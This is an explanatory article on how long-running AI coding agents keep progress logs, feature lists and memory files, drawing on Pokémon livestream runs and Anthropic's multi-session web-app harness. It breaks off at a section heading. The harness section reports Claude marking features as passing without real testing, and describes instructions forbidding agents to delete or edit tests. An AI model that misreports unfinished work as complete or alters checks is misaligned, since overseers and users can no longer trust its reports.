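# Progress notes and memory files kept by long-running coding agents

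## Why an agent that works for hours needs written notes

Coding agents are programs in which a large language model writes, tests and repairs software with little human help. Developers now give them jobs that last hours or days, and during these jobs the agents keep progress logs, to-do lists and notes on how the code works. A model can take in only so much text at once, and a long job produces more than that, so anything a later stage needs from an earlier one has to be saved in a file. It is hard to establish how much these files improve the work, and to what extent agents write them because someone told them to.

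Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". Anthropic develops the Claude models, and much of the public writing on this subject comes from the company. The model produces a request to run a command or edit a file, ordinary software called the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text. This repeats until the task ends. The harness also supplies the prompts, the tools and any memory, and it restarts the model when a run stops.

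The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A session is one stretch of work that starts with an empty or freshly loaded window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses "session" differently, to mean the complete log of events, which can outlast many windows.

According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, everything in a request counts against the context window: the standing instructions, tool descriptions, every earlier message and tool result, and the model's own output, including its reasoning. Recent Claude models have a window of one million tokens, while older ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 have 200,000. If the input alone exceeds the limit, the request fails with an error.

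Tool results take up most of a long-running agent's context window. In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) ran an agent that read and compared eight synthetic review articles on ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. After five turns the window held 335,279 tokens, 96.3% of them from the articles. A model with a 200,000-token window would have stopped after the third turn. A coding agent reads different material, but it accumulates text in the same way as it opens files, runs test suites and searches logs for hours. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) states that most complex projects do not fit in one window, and compares the situation to a software team working in shifts where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

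Larger context windows ease the problem but don't remove it, because models still recall long texts imperfectly and a window of any size ends with its session. In *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens*, the German announcement of million-token windows for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic promises developers that they will no longer have to summarise and prune long histories. The same page reports that Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MRCR v2, a test of recall from long texts. Anthropic presents this as the best result among leading models at that length, but it is well short of complete recall. Engineers use the term context rot for this effect: the more tokens in the window, the less accurately the model retrieves any one of them. Anthropic attributes it partly to architecture, because the model relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs. Training texts also tend to be short.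 The decline is gradual, but despite the promise in its announcement, Anthropic still recommends summarising as the main strategy for long-running agents in its documentation of October 2026.

### Compaction and context resets

When a context window is nearly full, a harness can compact it or reset it. Compaction replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the same session continues with the shortened history. A context reset clears the window, and the agent starts again from files and an initial prompt.

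Compaction, which replaces an agent's history with a summary, preserves continuity but loses detail. Anthropic designed the summary in Claude Code, its coding agent, to retain design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the agent also gets back the five files it opened most recently. In one of Isabella He's runs, a summary of 2,783 tokens replaced a history of more than 300,000. A check of the summary found all three central facts it looked for, but none of three obscure figures from the source articles' appendix tables. This was a single demonstration, and the check only searched for strings such as "18" and "60". Such strings can occur in a summary for other reasons, so the three misses are better evidence than the three hits.

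Writing the summary takes a model call, but the larger problem is that the model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the next steps will require. Anthropic calls such choices irreversible and notes that the dropped messages can be recovered only if the harness has stored them elsewhere. A customer quoted in the announcement of the larger windows said that over 100,000 tokens went to searching through monitoring data, databases and source code, then compaction removed the details and debugging went in circles. Companies choose such quotations to sell products, but the complaint is consistent with what the summary in the demonstration left out.

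A reset discards everything in the window, so the next session has only the code and the handoff files to work from. Anthropic found that this fresh start mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because compaction did not eliminate its "context anxiety", a tendency to wrap up work early as the window seems to fill. However, the handoff must contain enough for the next session to continue the work. If it omits an approach that failed, the next session may well try that approach again. Anthropic also lists more complicated orchestration, extra tokens and longer waits among the drawbacks.

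Memory files are any files an agent writes so that it can read them after the original text has left its context window. After a reset, they are the main way to pass information from one session to the next, while under compaction they provide a second copy that the summariser doesn't alter. Isabella He shows this second use in a run that combined compaction with a memory directory. The agent saved a note of about 2,600 tokens on the first four articles, the harness later compacted the window, and the agent reopened the note on the next turn.

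### What the files hold

A progress file is a log of what the agent has done, what failed and what comes next. Anthropic's *Memory tool* recommends that the first session set up the log before any substantive work, that every later session begin by reading it, and that each session update it before ending. If a session breaks off before updating the log, the next session starts from an outdated one.

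A feature list records requirements, each marked as passing or failing, and the agent picks its next piece of work from it. A to-do list is a looser, usually shorter-lived version. The weak point of a feature list is its marks. If a feature is marked as passing once its code is written, the next session will move on to something else while the feature is still broken. Anthropic therefore advises marking a feature complete only after an end-to-end check.

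Other notes record how things work and can stay useful after the job is over, such as the command that builds the project, the cause of a puzzling bug, or a preference the user expressed in a correction. Claude Code writes such notes in what He's guide calls auto memory. It also reads files named CLAUDE.md, in which developers write their own rules and describe the project's architecture. The two can look much alike on disk, but files written by people are not evidence of how agents take notes.

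A scratch directory holds temporary scripts, intermediate results and working notes that are not part of the product. For example, Claude Code can save the result of a database query to a file and print only its first or last lines, which keeps the full data out of the context window. Real files often mix these functions. The agent's note from one of the ageing-research runs began with a list of the articles it had read and a line marking the session as complete, followed by the lifespans of worms and mice.

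Even without notes, a software project records a good deal. The code shows the program's current state, and running the tests shows which of the tested parts work. Git, the version-control tool that most such projects use, keeps every committed change with its date and message and can restore earlier versions. File names, folder structure and timestamps give further hints. Anthropic therefore used its progress file alongside the git history. A note that repeats the git log takes tokens to read and saves almost nothing. But the code and history normally leave out approaches the agent dropped before committing anything, the reasons for its choices, and the work that remains, unless someone puts these in a comment or commit message.

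### Degrees of prompting

If an agent was prompted to keep notes, they are weak evidence that it does so on its own, so it helps to sort records by how they came to exist.

| Degree | How the record comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The harness writes it | A hosting service appends every event of a run to a log |
| Ordered | A prompt asks for it at that moment | The task requires a note on four articles before the agent opens the next four |
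| Standing instruction | General instructions ask for notes throughout the work | The system prompt tells the agent to record its progress as it goes |
| Offered | The agent has a memory tool but no instruction to use it | A notepad appears in the list of tools and the prompt never mentions it |
| Unprompted | Nothing in the prompt or the tools points to notes | An agent with a plain file editor, told only to fix a bug, creates a file called NOTES.md |

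Anthropic's memory tool, which lets Claude create and edit files in its own directory, comes with a standing instruction to use it, so it is more than "offered". When a developer switches the tool on, the API (the interface through which programs call the model) adds a passage to the system prompt, even if the developer wrote nothing about notes. The passage instructs Claude to view the memory directory before doing anything else and to record status and progress as it works, and warns that its "context window might be reset at any moment". The agent in Isabella He's memory runs had even more explicit instructions, because the first task also told it to save its findings for a later session.

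The "unprompted" row describes only the text of a run. The coding agent Devin wrote notes without being asked when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a model may have learned the habit in training, and that cannot be ruled out from a transcript.

### When a note pays for itself

A rough calculation shows what the value of a note depends on. The numbers are invented for illustration, and all costs are in tokens. Let W be the cost of writing the note, R the cost of reading it, and D the cost of rediscovering its content without it. Let E be the cost of acting on the note if it is false, p the chance that it is right, and k the number of later sessions that read it. Each later session pays R, saves D with probability p and loses E with probability 1 − p. The cost of writing falls due once. The expected net saving is

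k[pD − R − (1 − p)E] − W.

With W = 3,000, R = 2,000, D = 30,000, E = 200,000 and k = 10, a note that has p = 0.95 saves 28,500 − 2,000 − 10,000 = 16,500 tokens in each later session. Over ten sessions, after subtracting the 3,000 tokens used to write it, the note saves 162,000. At p = 0.85, each session instead loses 6,500 tokens (25,500 − 2,000 − 30,000), and the note uses 68,000 more tokens than it saves. The note breaks even at p = (E + R + W/k) / (D + E), which is 202,300 / 230,000, or about 0.88.

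On these numbers, raising accuracy by one percentage point saves 23,000 tokens, while halving the tokens used to write and read the note saves 11,500. Writing more notes of the same quality doesn't help either, since two such notes at p = 0.85 lose 136,000 tokens. So accuracy can matter more than quantity, and a note that is right 85% of the time can be worse than no note.

The break-even point depends mostly on E and D. If a failing test exposes the false note quickly, so that E is 30,000 instead of 200,000, the break-even point drops to about 0.54. It also drops when recovering the content takes many tokens. In Isabella He's comparison, a note of about 3,000 tokens saved a follow-up session from rereading four articles totaling about 165,000 tokens. That session's context peaked at 172,623 tokens, compared with 333,977 for a session that started with an empty memory directory. Reading the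 note took roughly 3,700 tokens. With those figures and E still at 200,000, a note for a single later session breaks even at about 0.57. The comparison used only one run of each kind and measured reading, not the quality of the final text. The result also depended on thorough notes; according to the guide, the agent would have gone back to the articles if the notes had been sparse.

The formula also assumes that a false note stays false through all ten sessions. If the first session to act on it also corrects it, without using extra tokens, the case with p = 0.85 goes from losing 68,000 tokens to saving 242,500. Revising old notes may therefore be more useful than adding new ones, and some harnesses now automate it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns such as recurring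 mistakes, and updates the memory either automatically or after a developer reviews the changes.

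## Pokémon runs: what the models wrote down and whether they read it

Some of the longest public records of language models working from their own notes come from runs of Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from the 1990s. The player walks a character across a grid of towns, caves and buildings, wins eight badges by beating "gym leaders", and solves boulder puzzles in a cave called Victory Road to reach the final battles. An average person finishes the game in about 26 hours. Language models have often needed weeks or months, so they depend on notes much as a long-running coding agent does. Several of these runs were livestreamed, so outsiders could see what a model wrote down and what it did next.

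### The ClaudePlaysPokemon loop

David Hershey, who works at Anthropic, created the livestream ClaudePlaysPokemon, which began in early 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The harness behind that first stream repeated the same cycle:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the tool descriptions, the standing instructions, the whole knowledge base (the model's notes), the latest summary and everything that has happened since that summary.
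2. The model looks at the newest screenshot, reasons about it and calls one of three tools. It can press buttons, name a spot on the screen for a navigator to walk to, or edit the knowledge base.
3. The harness carries out the call in an emulator and returns a new screenshot. It adds facts from the game's memory, such as the character's coordinates, the items in the bag and the health of each Pokémon.
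4. The history grows by one exchange. Once it passes a set number of turns, the harness asks the model for a detailed summary, deletes the history and puts the summary at the head of a new one.
5. After each summary, a second model checks the knowledge base for contradictions, outdated entries and gaps, and sends its comments to the first.

A "step" in the figures below is roughly one decision by the model followed by its result. It can cover one button press or several.

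The knowledge base had four sections, for current status, game progress, objectives and inventory. It was stored outside the conversation history, so summarizing the history did not change it. In one early entry, Claude recorded that it was at the entrance of the Pokémon Center, where injured Pokémon heal, but it was standing in front of an ordinary house. The error lasted only a few steps, because nothing happened when Claude tried to go in.

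Anthropic did not show the system prompt on the stream, but described it as mostly tips on using the tools, with a few reminders to use the knowledge base and not to trust the model's own knowledge of the game. The model therefore kept notes because of a standing instruction, and was also told to write the summaries. The stream can show what a model chooses to write and whether it acts on it afterwards.

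The memory design changed along with the models. At one point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could create any number of files, which usually hurt its performance, according to one viewer. For Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, the harness supplied a single memory file, which reportedly worked much better. LessWrong commenter Joshua Levine quotes several changes for Opus 4.5 from the project's own list, all concerning navigation. For example, the navigator gained support for crossing water and stopped routing the character over floor tiles that send it spinning in another direction.

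Most of the detail on the later runs comes from one devoted viewer, an unnamed friend of Julian Bradshaw. Bradshaw edited the friend's observations and posted them on LessWrong. According to the discussion under Bradshaw's *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), Hershey also took away support over time, including the second model (which viewers called "Critic Claude"), hints about the visuals and some general advice. He lifted earlier limits on memory files and button presses as well. Different Claude models on this stream therefore rarely played under the same conditions.

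### How the notes changed from model to model

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the memory folders of two models after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and was still in the second town. Its notes recorded what characters in the game said, much like a transcript, and two files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. In one of them, it wrote that Weedle is poisonous and Caterpie is not, and called this crucial for future encounters. Opus 4.6 had 10 files sorted into directories, three badges, and a file of lessons from its own failures. Those lessons were that the bag holds at most 20 items, that the entry point to a maze of spinning tiles determines where it leads, and that one basement wall is solid along its whole length.

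The second set of notes is clearly more useful to a player. But Opus 4.6 was also the stronger model in most other respects, so the three badges can't be attributed to the files. Progress in the game probably also improved the notes, because a player who has reached the mazes has more failures to learn from than one who is still in the second town. Anthropic also picked the samples to illustrate how much its models had improved.

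Claude 3.7 Sonnet came between these two. Bradshaw's friend describes it as a diligent note-taker that only rarely seemed to read its notes, so unpredictably that viewers speculated in the chat about whether it would consult them this time, and which part. In the first version of the harness, however, every prompt included the whole knowledge base, so the model had nothing to open, and viewers could only see that its moves ignored the notes. When the notes are in separate files, the model may also never have opened the right one, which needs a different fix from ignoring notes already in the prompt.

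Claude could also delete notes it still needed. On its third attempt at the game, Claude 3.7 got out of a cave called Mt. Moon by letting all its Pokémon faint, which returns the player to a Pokémon Center. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* reports that Claude then deleted all its notes on the cave because it wrongly believed it had found the way through. No errors in the notes have been reported, but Claude had to go through the cave again without them.

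When Anthropic launched Opus 4 in May 2025, it claimed large gains in memory and gave an example from Pokémon, where the model had used its access to local files to write itself a "Navigation Guide". Anthropic did not say in the announcement how far the model got in the game. Hershey told a Wired reporter that Opus 4 had made no more progress than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had three badges. On the public stream, Opus 4 worked with the single file the harness provided, so the guide presumably came from a different setup.

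That result weakens the argument that better notes lead to better play. Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 didn't get further in the story either, although the newer models reached the sticking points faster. Better notes may account for some of that speed. The models got stuck mostly because they couldn't make out what was on the screen, and notes about places a model has already been are little help when it can't recognise a door.

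In late 2025, viewers saw Opus 4.5 act on its notes. It referred back to roughly the last 15 minutes, avoided obstacles it had already met, and repeated routes it had written down. According to Bradshaw's friend, if it did something once and recorded how, it could do it again. The best example came a little later, in a large park called the Safari Zone. Opus 4.5 searched the park methodically and left after about 8,000 steps with one of the two abilities it needed, having ignored the item that unlocks the other. Much later, when it could not go on without that item, it followed its stored notes back and got there quickly. The original visit was no longer in its context window, so it probably could not have repeated the route so directly without the notes.

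### Where Opus 4.5 got stuck, and why

The same viewer also describes many failures, most of which have little to do with notes. To enter the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader, the player has to cut down a small tree that blocks the path. Opus 4.5 spent about four days, or around 8,000 steps, circling the top of the gym. It had identified cutting as part of the solution, so it tried to cut through the roof. The tree appeared on screen several times, but the model walked past it while looking for an open path. Sometimes it noticed the tree minutes later on the way back, once it had stopped looking for a path. It eventually gave up and moved on to another part of the game. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the right tree almost immediately.

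Claude took about 9,000 of those 13,000 steps to get past a single spot in a maze called the Team Rocket Hideout. The only way forward was over two arrow tiles on the left, but Claude had correctly identified that its goal lay to the right. It stood there dozens of times and seemed to register the tiles fewer than five times. It also mistook a grey wall there for the elevator it was looking for, although it had seen the real one earlier.

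The viewer attributes these failures to fixation. Opus 4.5 overlooked things it wasn't searching for, and close to a goal it tended to see what it hoped to find. Better notes might have limited the effects of this fixation, but would not have removed it. For example, a note with the tree's position could have ended the search at Erika's gym on one of those return trips.

The writer separately claims that a single wrong assumption in a note could hold up progress for days, while a good note allowed play at a human level. This impression deserves some weight because the writer watched for hundreds of hours. But the two longest delays described in detail at that point, at the gym and in the Hideout, are cases of poor vision and fixation, so they aren't evidence of what false notes do.

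Opus 4.5 kept playing for some weeks after this account appeared, and in February 2026 another LessWrong writer reported that it was in Victory Road with all eight badges after 230,000 steps. That writer thought most of the earlier observations still held, including the dependence on notes, but credited the model's progress mostly to persistence, since a person with the same weaknesses would have quit long before. The follow-up and Bradshaw's later retrospective together allow a rough breakdown of where the steps went.

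| Obstacle | Steps | What went wrong | Role of the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erika's gym | about 8,000 | Overlooked a tree in plain view | None reported |
| Team Rocket Hideout, one spot | about 9,000 | Ignored tiles that led away from the goal | None reported |
| Silph Co., an office tower | just over 50,000 | Took items on the floor for worthless and often failed to see them | Lost track of which floors it had covered |
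| Safari Zone | about 8,000 | Left a required item behind | Supported the search and the later return |
| Cinnabar Mansion | about 112,000 | Could not work out which switch moved which barrier | Recorded wrong conclusions again and again |

Silph Co. and the Mansion together took about 162,000 steps, roughly 70% of the total in February. The Mansion best supports the viewer's claim, since Claude kept writing mistaken notes and acting on them. Even there, the errors started because Claude couldn't follow a puzzle.

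The mistake at Silph Co. is harder to classify. The player needs a key card that lies on the floor in a remote part of the building, and Opus 4.5 passed over it for weeks because it believed such items were worthless. That belief may have been stored in a note, which would explain how it lasted through many summaries. But the model's weights were fixed, so it may instead have formed the belief afresh each time it saw an item on the floor. Bradshaw's friend had seen no other Claude so sure that floor items were worthless, which suggests a habit of this particular model. If so, a clean memory file would not have helped. A recurring error is therefore not enough to show that a note is preserving it.

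### How a false note keeps itself alive

The viewer compared Claude to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and constantly writes notes to keep track of life. The comparison fits quite well, because the model keeps what it learned in training, remembers the last stretch of play, and has only its notes for everything in between. But the comparison is too generous to the model in one respect. People with amnesia can still pick up new skills through practice, while a model with fixed weights gains nothing from walking the same corridor a hundred times. The notes are also only in words, so the model may have to work out again what an item on the floor looks like, which, as one commenter pointed out, a child would know by the last cave.

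A model that relies on its notes can't easily tell a true one from a false one. The harness makes this harder because the next summary drops the screenshot that would expose a mistake, while the note stays in later prompts. The model plans around the note, so it tends to avoid the place where it would discover the mistake. When the plan fails, it writes more notes to explain the failure as if the first one were right.

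The clearest example comes from a hobbyist's blog post, *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, which describes a harness that gives the model only a screenshot and its own notes on each turn. In an early run, a small model running on the blogger's own machine wrote "All movement directions fail". It then relied on that note over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until the blogger abandoned the run. The model received the note on every turn, along with a screenshot that should have cast doubt on it.

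The blogger then added a rule to the prompt telling the model that its notes were its own past guesses, and that if it had written that the game was frozen, it should look at the screen again and try one concrete action. Claude Fable 5, a far stronger model, later played 2,000 turns under this rule and did not get stuck in that way. Both the model and the prompt had changed, so it's unclear which made the difference. The rule is easy to add, though, and the reasoning behind it is sound.

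Google observed the same problem in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played Pokémon Blue, a sister version of Red, in a separate livestream. Its technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) uses the term "context poisoning" for misinformation about the game that gets into several parts of the context, including the goals and the summary. According to the report, this can take very long to undo, and the model may meanwhile pursue impossible or irrelevant goals. A false goal is probably worse than a false fact, because the model plans all its later steps around it. An error that appears in both the summary and the goal list also seems to be confirmed by two sources, although the model wrote one from the other.

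Some of the errors came from outside the game. In the original Red and Blue, the player can give a thirsty guard any drink from a vending machine. Later remakes require tea, an item the original doesn't have. According to Google's report, Gemini repeatedly became convinced that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. For a second run, its developer told the model to play as if it were new to the game.

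Instructions like that only partly work. The hobbyist's prompt also told Fable 5 to ignore what it remembered about Pokémon, but at turn 78 the model wrote in its notes which Pokémon its rival was about to choose. It also noted which town to visit and whom to talk to well before the game gave it a parcel to deliver. Other notes in the same run did come from play. After bumping into a ledge, the model wrote that ledges can only be crossed downwards, and it never tried to go up one again. An outsider can't tell the two kinds of notes apart by reading them, so a full notebook may come as much from walkthroughs in the training data as from anything the model found out.

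The notes are also at greater risk when the model tidies them. Opus 4.6 recorded what the floor switches in Victory Road look like, and by one commenter's recollection this helped it with the next puzzles until it deleted the note in an overzealous clean-up. The deleted note was correct. Revising old notes helps only if the model can tell which ones are wrong, and in a game there is often no quick way to check. A coding agent can check more easily if its project has good tests, though it can still leave out something important just as easily.

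### Opus 4.7 finishes the game

Opus 4.6 started the game from the beginning in February 2026. It reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, compared with roughly 200,000 for Opus 4.5, but then made almost no progress for months. The player has to push boulders onto floor switches to get through. According to Bradshaw's retrospective, neither model could see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but this method became hopeless as the rooms got larger.

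The commenter who remembered the deleted note disagrees with that diagnosis. They say Opus 4.6 did see that one tile looked different, and sometimes guessed that it was a switch, but more often dismissed it as decoration and went back to pushing boulders at random. That would be a failure of reasoning, with some loss of visual memory. If the commenter is right, memory mattered more in Victory Road than the retrospective suggests. A model that could see the switch would have been able to use a description of it in later puzzles, but the description wouldn't have helped if the model couldn't see the switch at all.

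Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red in May 2026. Hershey had given it two new tools, one for zooming in on part of the screen and one for saving screenshots for reference. He had also let the model press the same button several times in one step during conversations and menus, and queue longer sequences of moves. This probably saved a lot of context in Victory Road, where a player has to run away from one random fight after another.

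Bradshaw and his friend credit the win mainly to Opus 4.7's better vision, which let it see the switches without zooming in. They found the saved screenshots useful only "around the edges". In one town, Claude mistook the Pokémon Center for a shop because of its blue roof, then realized from a saved screenshot that it had walked past the right building. This small example suggests that some facts are easier to keep as a picture than as a sentence.

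In Victory Road, Claude wrote down its solutions to the boulder puzzles and, according to a commenter, used them to solve the same puzzles quickly on later visits. But with one switch, it took nearly a day to keep pushing the boulder to the left, even though it could read both its notes and its screenshots, which placed the switch there. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches Dig. Earlier Claudes had often used this ability to escape from caves in frustration, which resets the puzzles.

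Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) puts the winning run at about 112,000 steps. Bradshaw gives the same number for the time Opus 4.5 spent in Cinnabar Mansion alone, so the two figures may have been confused and the total is uncertain.

A month later, Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, in about 50 hours of play, according to Planned Obsolescence. Anthropic said the model had only raw screenshots, without maps or navigation aids, but did not publish the harness. A run of that length needs some form of memory, and the hobbyist guesses that the harness combined summaries with notes.

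### What the step counts leave out

Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished Pokémon Blue a year before Claude finished Red. BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* quotes the developer behind the stream, who goes by Joel Z, describing himself as a software engineer "unaffiliated with Google". Gemini's first run took 106,505 steps and 813 hours. In late 2025 GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer and more complex game, in 9,454 steps and 108 hours. These figures don't show that GPT-5.1 remembered better, mainly because the two runs used different harnesses.

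Joel Z's original harness for Gemini drew a map that filled in as the model explored. It supplied data on which tiles the character could walk on, and specialised helper agents for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles. The GPT run also had a map, along with prompts that, in harnesses of this type, push the model to explore nearly everything first. Such a map is itself a memory file, which the harness writes automatically and almost without error. Claude had to put much of the same information into words, from screenshots it often misread. A model with a map may take fewer steps because it needs its notes less, so a lower step count is weak evidence that its notes were good.

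Developers also put a lot of work into these harnesses, watching where a model failed and changing the tools until it stopped failing. In Gemini's first run, they made these changes while the game was still in progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro's second run, with a settled harness, took about half as long as the first. Later Gemini models finished with less and less help. By about March 2026, one had beaten Blue without the map, the tile data or the specialised helpers, although it could still write its own Python scripts to find paths. Bradshaw considers that harness comparable to Claude's, and suggests that Claude's vision had only just reached the level of Gemini's a year earlier.

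Step counts are also hard to compare, because a step can be one button press or a long sequence. GPT-5.1's run was about 11 times shorter than Gemini's first run in steps, but about 7.5 times shorter in hours. In the hobbyist's harness, Fable 5 averaged 3.3 presses per call, while a small local model pressed a single button 60% of the time. One commenter on Opus 4.7's win suspects that it used fewer steps than Opus 4.6 but needed more button presses to cover the same ground. If so, the apparent gain in efficiency would come from a change in the rules.

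Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (2026) describes an even more extreme case from September 2026, a model that produces no text and so cannot write notes. Jev picks from a list of options supplied by the harness, and it finished the game in under a week. Claude Opus 5 watched the log and reworded the options whenever Jev got stuck, and the developer and viewers also helped. The project's list of harness changes ran to 474 entries, most of which paired a failure with the fix it led to, making it a better record of lessons than most of the Claudes kept. Jev never read the list, but benefited because others used it to rebuild the harness.

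None of the complete games described here had a matching run without notes. A fair test of notes would be much smaller than a full playthrough. It would start the same model many times from one saved game in the middle of a run, in the same harness, with the original notes for half the copies and an empty file for the other half. A third group would get notes with a few false entries, to measure how long a mistake survives. The hobbyist's run cost about 3.7 cents per turn, so 20 runs of 1,000 turns each would cost roughly $740. Complete games cost far more, and their results depend on too many other things.

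## Anthropic's harness for building web applications over many sessions

A coding agent can usually run the program to check whether a note about it is true, an advantage over a model playing Pokémon. Anthropic relied on this in a harness it designed in 2025, which builds web applications over many context windows and passes the work along in files. Its engineers changed the design several times as the models improved, so the case also shows which files they kept once a model could work for hours without a reset.

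### Why compaction was not enough

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that even Opus 4.5, its best coding model at the time, fell short of a production-quality application when given a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", the website where people chat with Claude. The model worked in a loop across several context windows inside the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's general-purpose harness, which includes compaction. Anthropic reported that Claude failed in two ways.

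The first failure was that the agent tried to write nearly the whole application at once and often ran out of context in the middle. In the next session, the agent found a half-built feature without documentation, had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. The second failure came later in a project, when an agent starting a new session would see that several features already worked and declare the job done.

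Anthropic says compaction didn't prevent these failures because the summary doesn't always pass on clear instructions. That is probably not the full explanation, because neither failure is mainly a loss of memory. An agent that starts thirty features at once leaves thirty unfinished, and even an accurate summary of that state is hard to work from. An agent that stops early needs to know what is left to do, but a summary covers what has already happened. For example, a one-line request for a chat site doesn't mention renaming conversations, so a summary of the history won't mention it either unless the agent has already thought of it.

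### What the first session writes

The remedy was to give the first session a different job from all the others. Anthropic calls the first one the initializer agent and the later ones coding agents, but the names are a little misleading. According to a footnote in the Anthropic post, the two have the same system prompt, the same tools and the same harness, and differ only in the first message they receive. The initializer doesn't build features. It leaves four things for later sessions:

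- `init.sh`, a script that starts the development server, so that later sessions don't have to work out how to run the application.
- `claude-progress.txt`, a log of what each session has done.
- A feature list in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. For the claude.ai clone it held over 200 features, all marked as failing.
- A first git commit, which shows what files the initializer added.

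The feature list addresses both failures. It divides the work into pieces small enough for one session, and it lets an agent check whether the project is finished by counting the entries still marked as failing. An agent that finds 140 of them has clear evidence that work remains.

Anthropic also released example code, which ZengLeiPro republished on GitHub with its instructions as *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*. According to the instructions, the initializer takes several minutes to write 200 test cases, and the program may appear to hang during that time. Each later session takes 5 to 15 minutes, and the next one starts three seconds after it ends. If every session finishes one feature, 200 features take between 17 and 50 hours. The instructions suggest 20 to 50 features for a quicker demonstration.

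The same instructions call the feature list the "source of truth" and say that progress carries over through it and the git commits. `claude-progress.txt` appears only in a list of generated files, as session notes. The November post gives the log more weight, saying that it and the git history let a new session quickly understand the state of the work.

After some experimentation, Anthropic chose JSON for the feature list because the model was less likely to inappropriately change or overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one, though Anthropic gave no figures. A plausible reason is that Markdown looks like prose, which a model tends to rewrite when asked to update it, while a JSON entry has one obvious field to change. But Prabaker and Wilson (2026), of Anthropic's Applied AI team, point out in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the format doesn't stop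 a model from deleting entries.

The harness therefore also relied on instructions that told the coding agent to change nothing in the list except the pass mark. They warned in strong terms that removing or editing tests was unacceptable because it could lead to missing or faulty features. A developer could enforce the rule more safely than a warning does, with a few lines of code that compare the file before and after each session and reject any change except to the pass mark.

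### One feature through two sessions

One entry from the list for the claude.ai clone has this form, with shorter wording for the steps:

```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "New chat button creates a fresh conversation",
  "steps": [
    "Open the main page",
    "Click 'New Chat'",
    "Check that a conversation now exists",
    "Look for the welcome screen",
    "Find the conversation in the sidebar"
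  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Every coding session follows roughly the same routine:

1. The agent prints its working directory, because it may only edit files there.
2. It reads the progress file and the recent git history.
3. It reads the feature list and picks the most important feature that still fails.
4. It starts the application with `init.sh` and checks the basics. For the clone, this meant opening a new chat, sending a message and getting a response.
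5. It repairs anything that the check shows to be broken, and only then starts on the new feature.
6. It tests the feature in a browser, as a user would, and changes `passes` to `true` if every step works.
7. It commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file.

The check in step 4 comes before any new work because an agent that builds on a broken application usually makes the damage worse. Anthropic reports that limiting each session to one feature was also critical, since the model otherwise went back to doing too much at once.

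Anthropic published the entry for the "New Chat" button but not the logs of the sessions that worked on it, so this example is invented. Suppose the agent picks this entry in session 12. It adds the button, clicks it in the browser and gets a new conversation with a welcome screen, so the first four steps work. But the conversation doesn't show up in the sidebar until the agent reloads the page. The agent tries refetching the whole list of conversations after each click, but this makes the sidebar flicker, so it reverts the change. Running short of context, it leaves `passes` at `false`, commits the working button, and writes in the progress file that the sidebar doesn't update and that refetching the whole list causes flicker.

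The agent starts session 13 with an empty context window. It reads the log, reproduces the problem, and changes the code to insert the new conversation into the sidebar directly instead of fetching the list. All five steps now work, so it changes `false` to `true`, and the agent will skip this entry in session 14. It then commits and adds a line to the log.

From the feature list alone, the agent in session 13 would have learned only that the feature fails, which is also true of a feature nobody has started. The git history would have shown the code for the button. Only the log records the attempt that caused the flicker. Fetching the list again is the obvious fix, so without the log the agent would quite likely have tried it too and wasted a few minutes. The log is much more useful when the abandoned attempt took hours, but for a small feature like this one it's a convenience the project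 could do without.

The prompt for each session asks for these records, so they are not evidence that Claude takes notes on its own. On the scale of prompting, both the initializer's files and the later updates are "ordered". Anthropic wanted each session to end with code fit to merge into a project's main branch, meaning tidy, documented and free of major bugs. It found that the best way to get this was to ask the model for descriptive commits and a written summary. The runs with only a short request had left features undocumented.

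### When the pass mark is wrong

Claude initially tended to mark features as complete without testing them properly. It ran unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, or sent commands to the development server, but didn't notice when a feature failed for a user. Anthropic reported a dramatic improvement when it instructed Claude to test in a real browser through Puppeteer, an automation tool, but published no numbers. Claude still couldn't see some things through Puppeteer, such as the browser's own alert boxes, and features that used those boxes tended to have more bugs.

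Marking a broken feature as passing does much the same harm as the false notes in the Pokémon runs, because later sessions skip that feature. The check at the start of each session will find the fault only if it affects a basic function. Anthropic later conceded that applications from its earlier harnesses often looked impressive but had real bugs when someone tried to use them. Presumably many of those bugs were in features marked as passing, although Anthropic doesn't say so.

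The requirements in the list can also be wrong. In their talk, Wilson recalls that the earlier initializer could write out hundreds of features and force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. The ban on editing tests, which keeps sessions from deleting requirements they can't meet, makes this worse because it also keeps them from correcting requirements that make no sense. A possible compromise would be to let coding sessions record objections to requirements in a separate file and have a person or another agent decide.

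### Context anxiety and the end of resets

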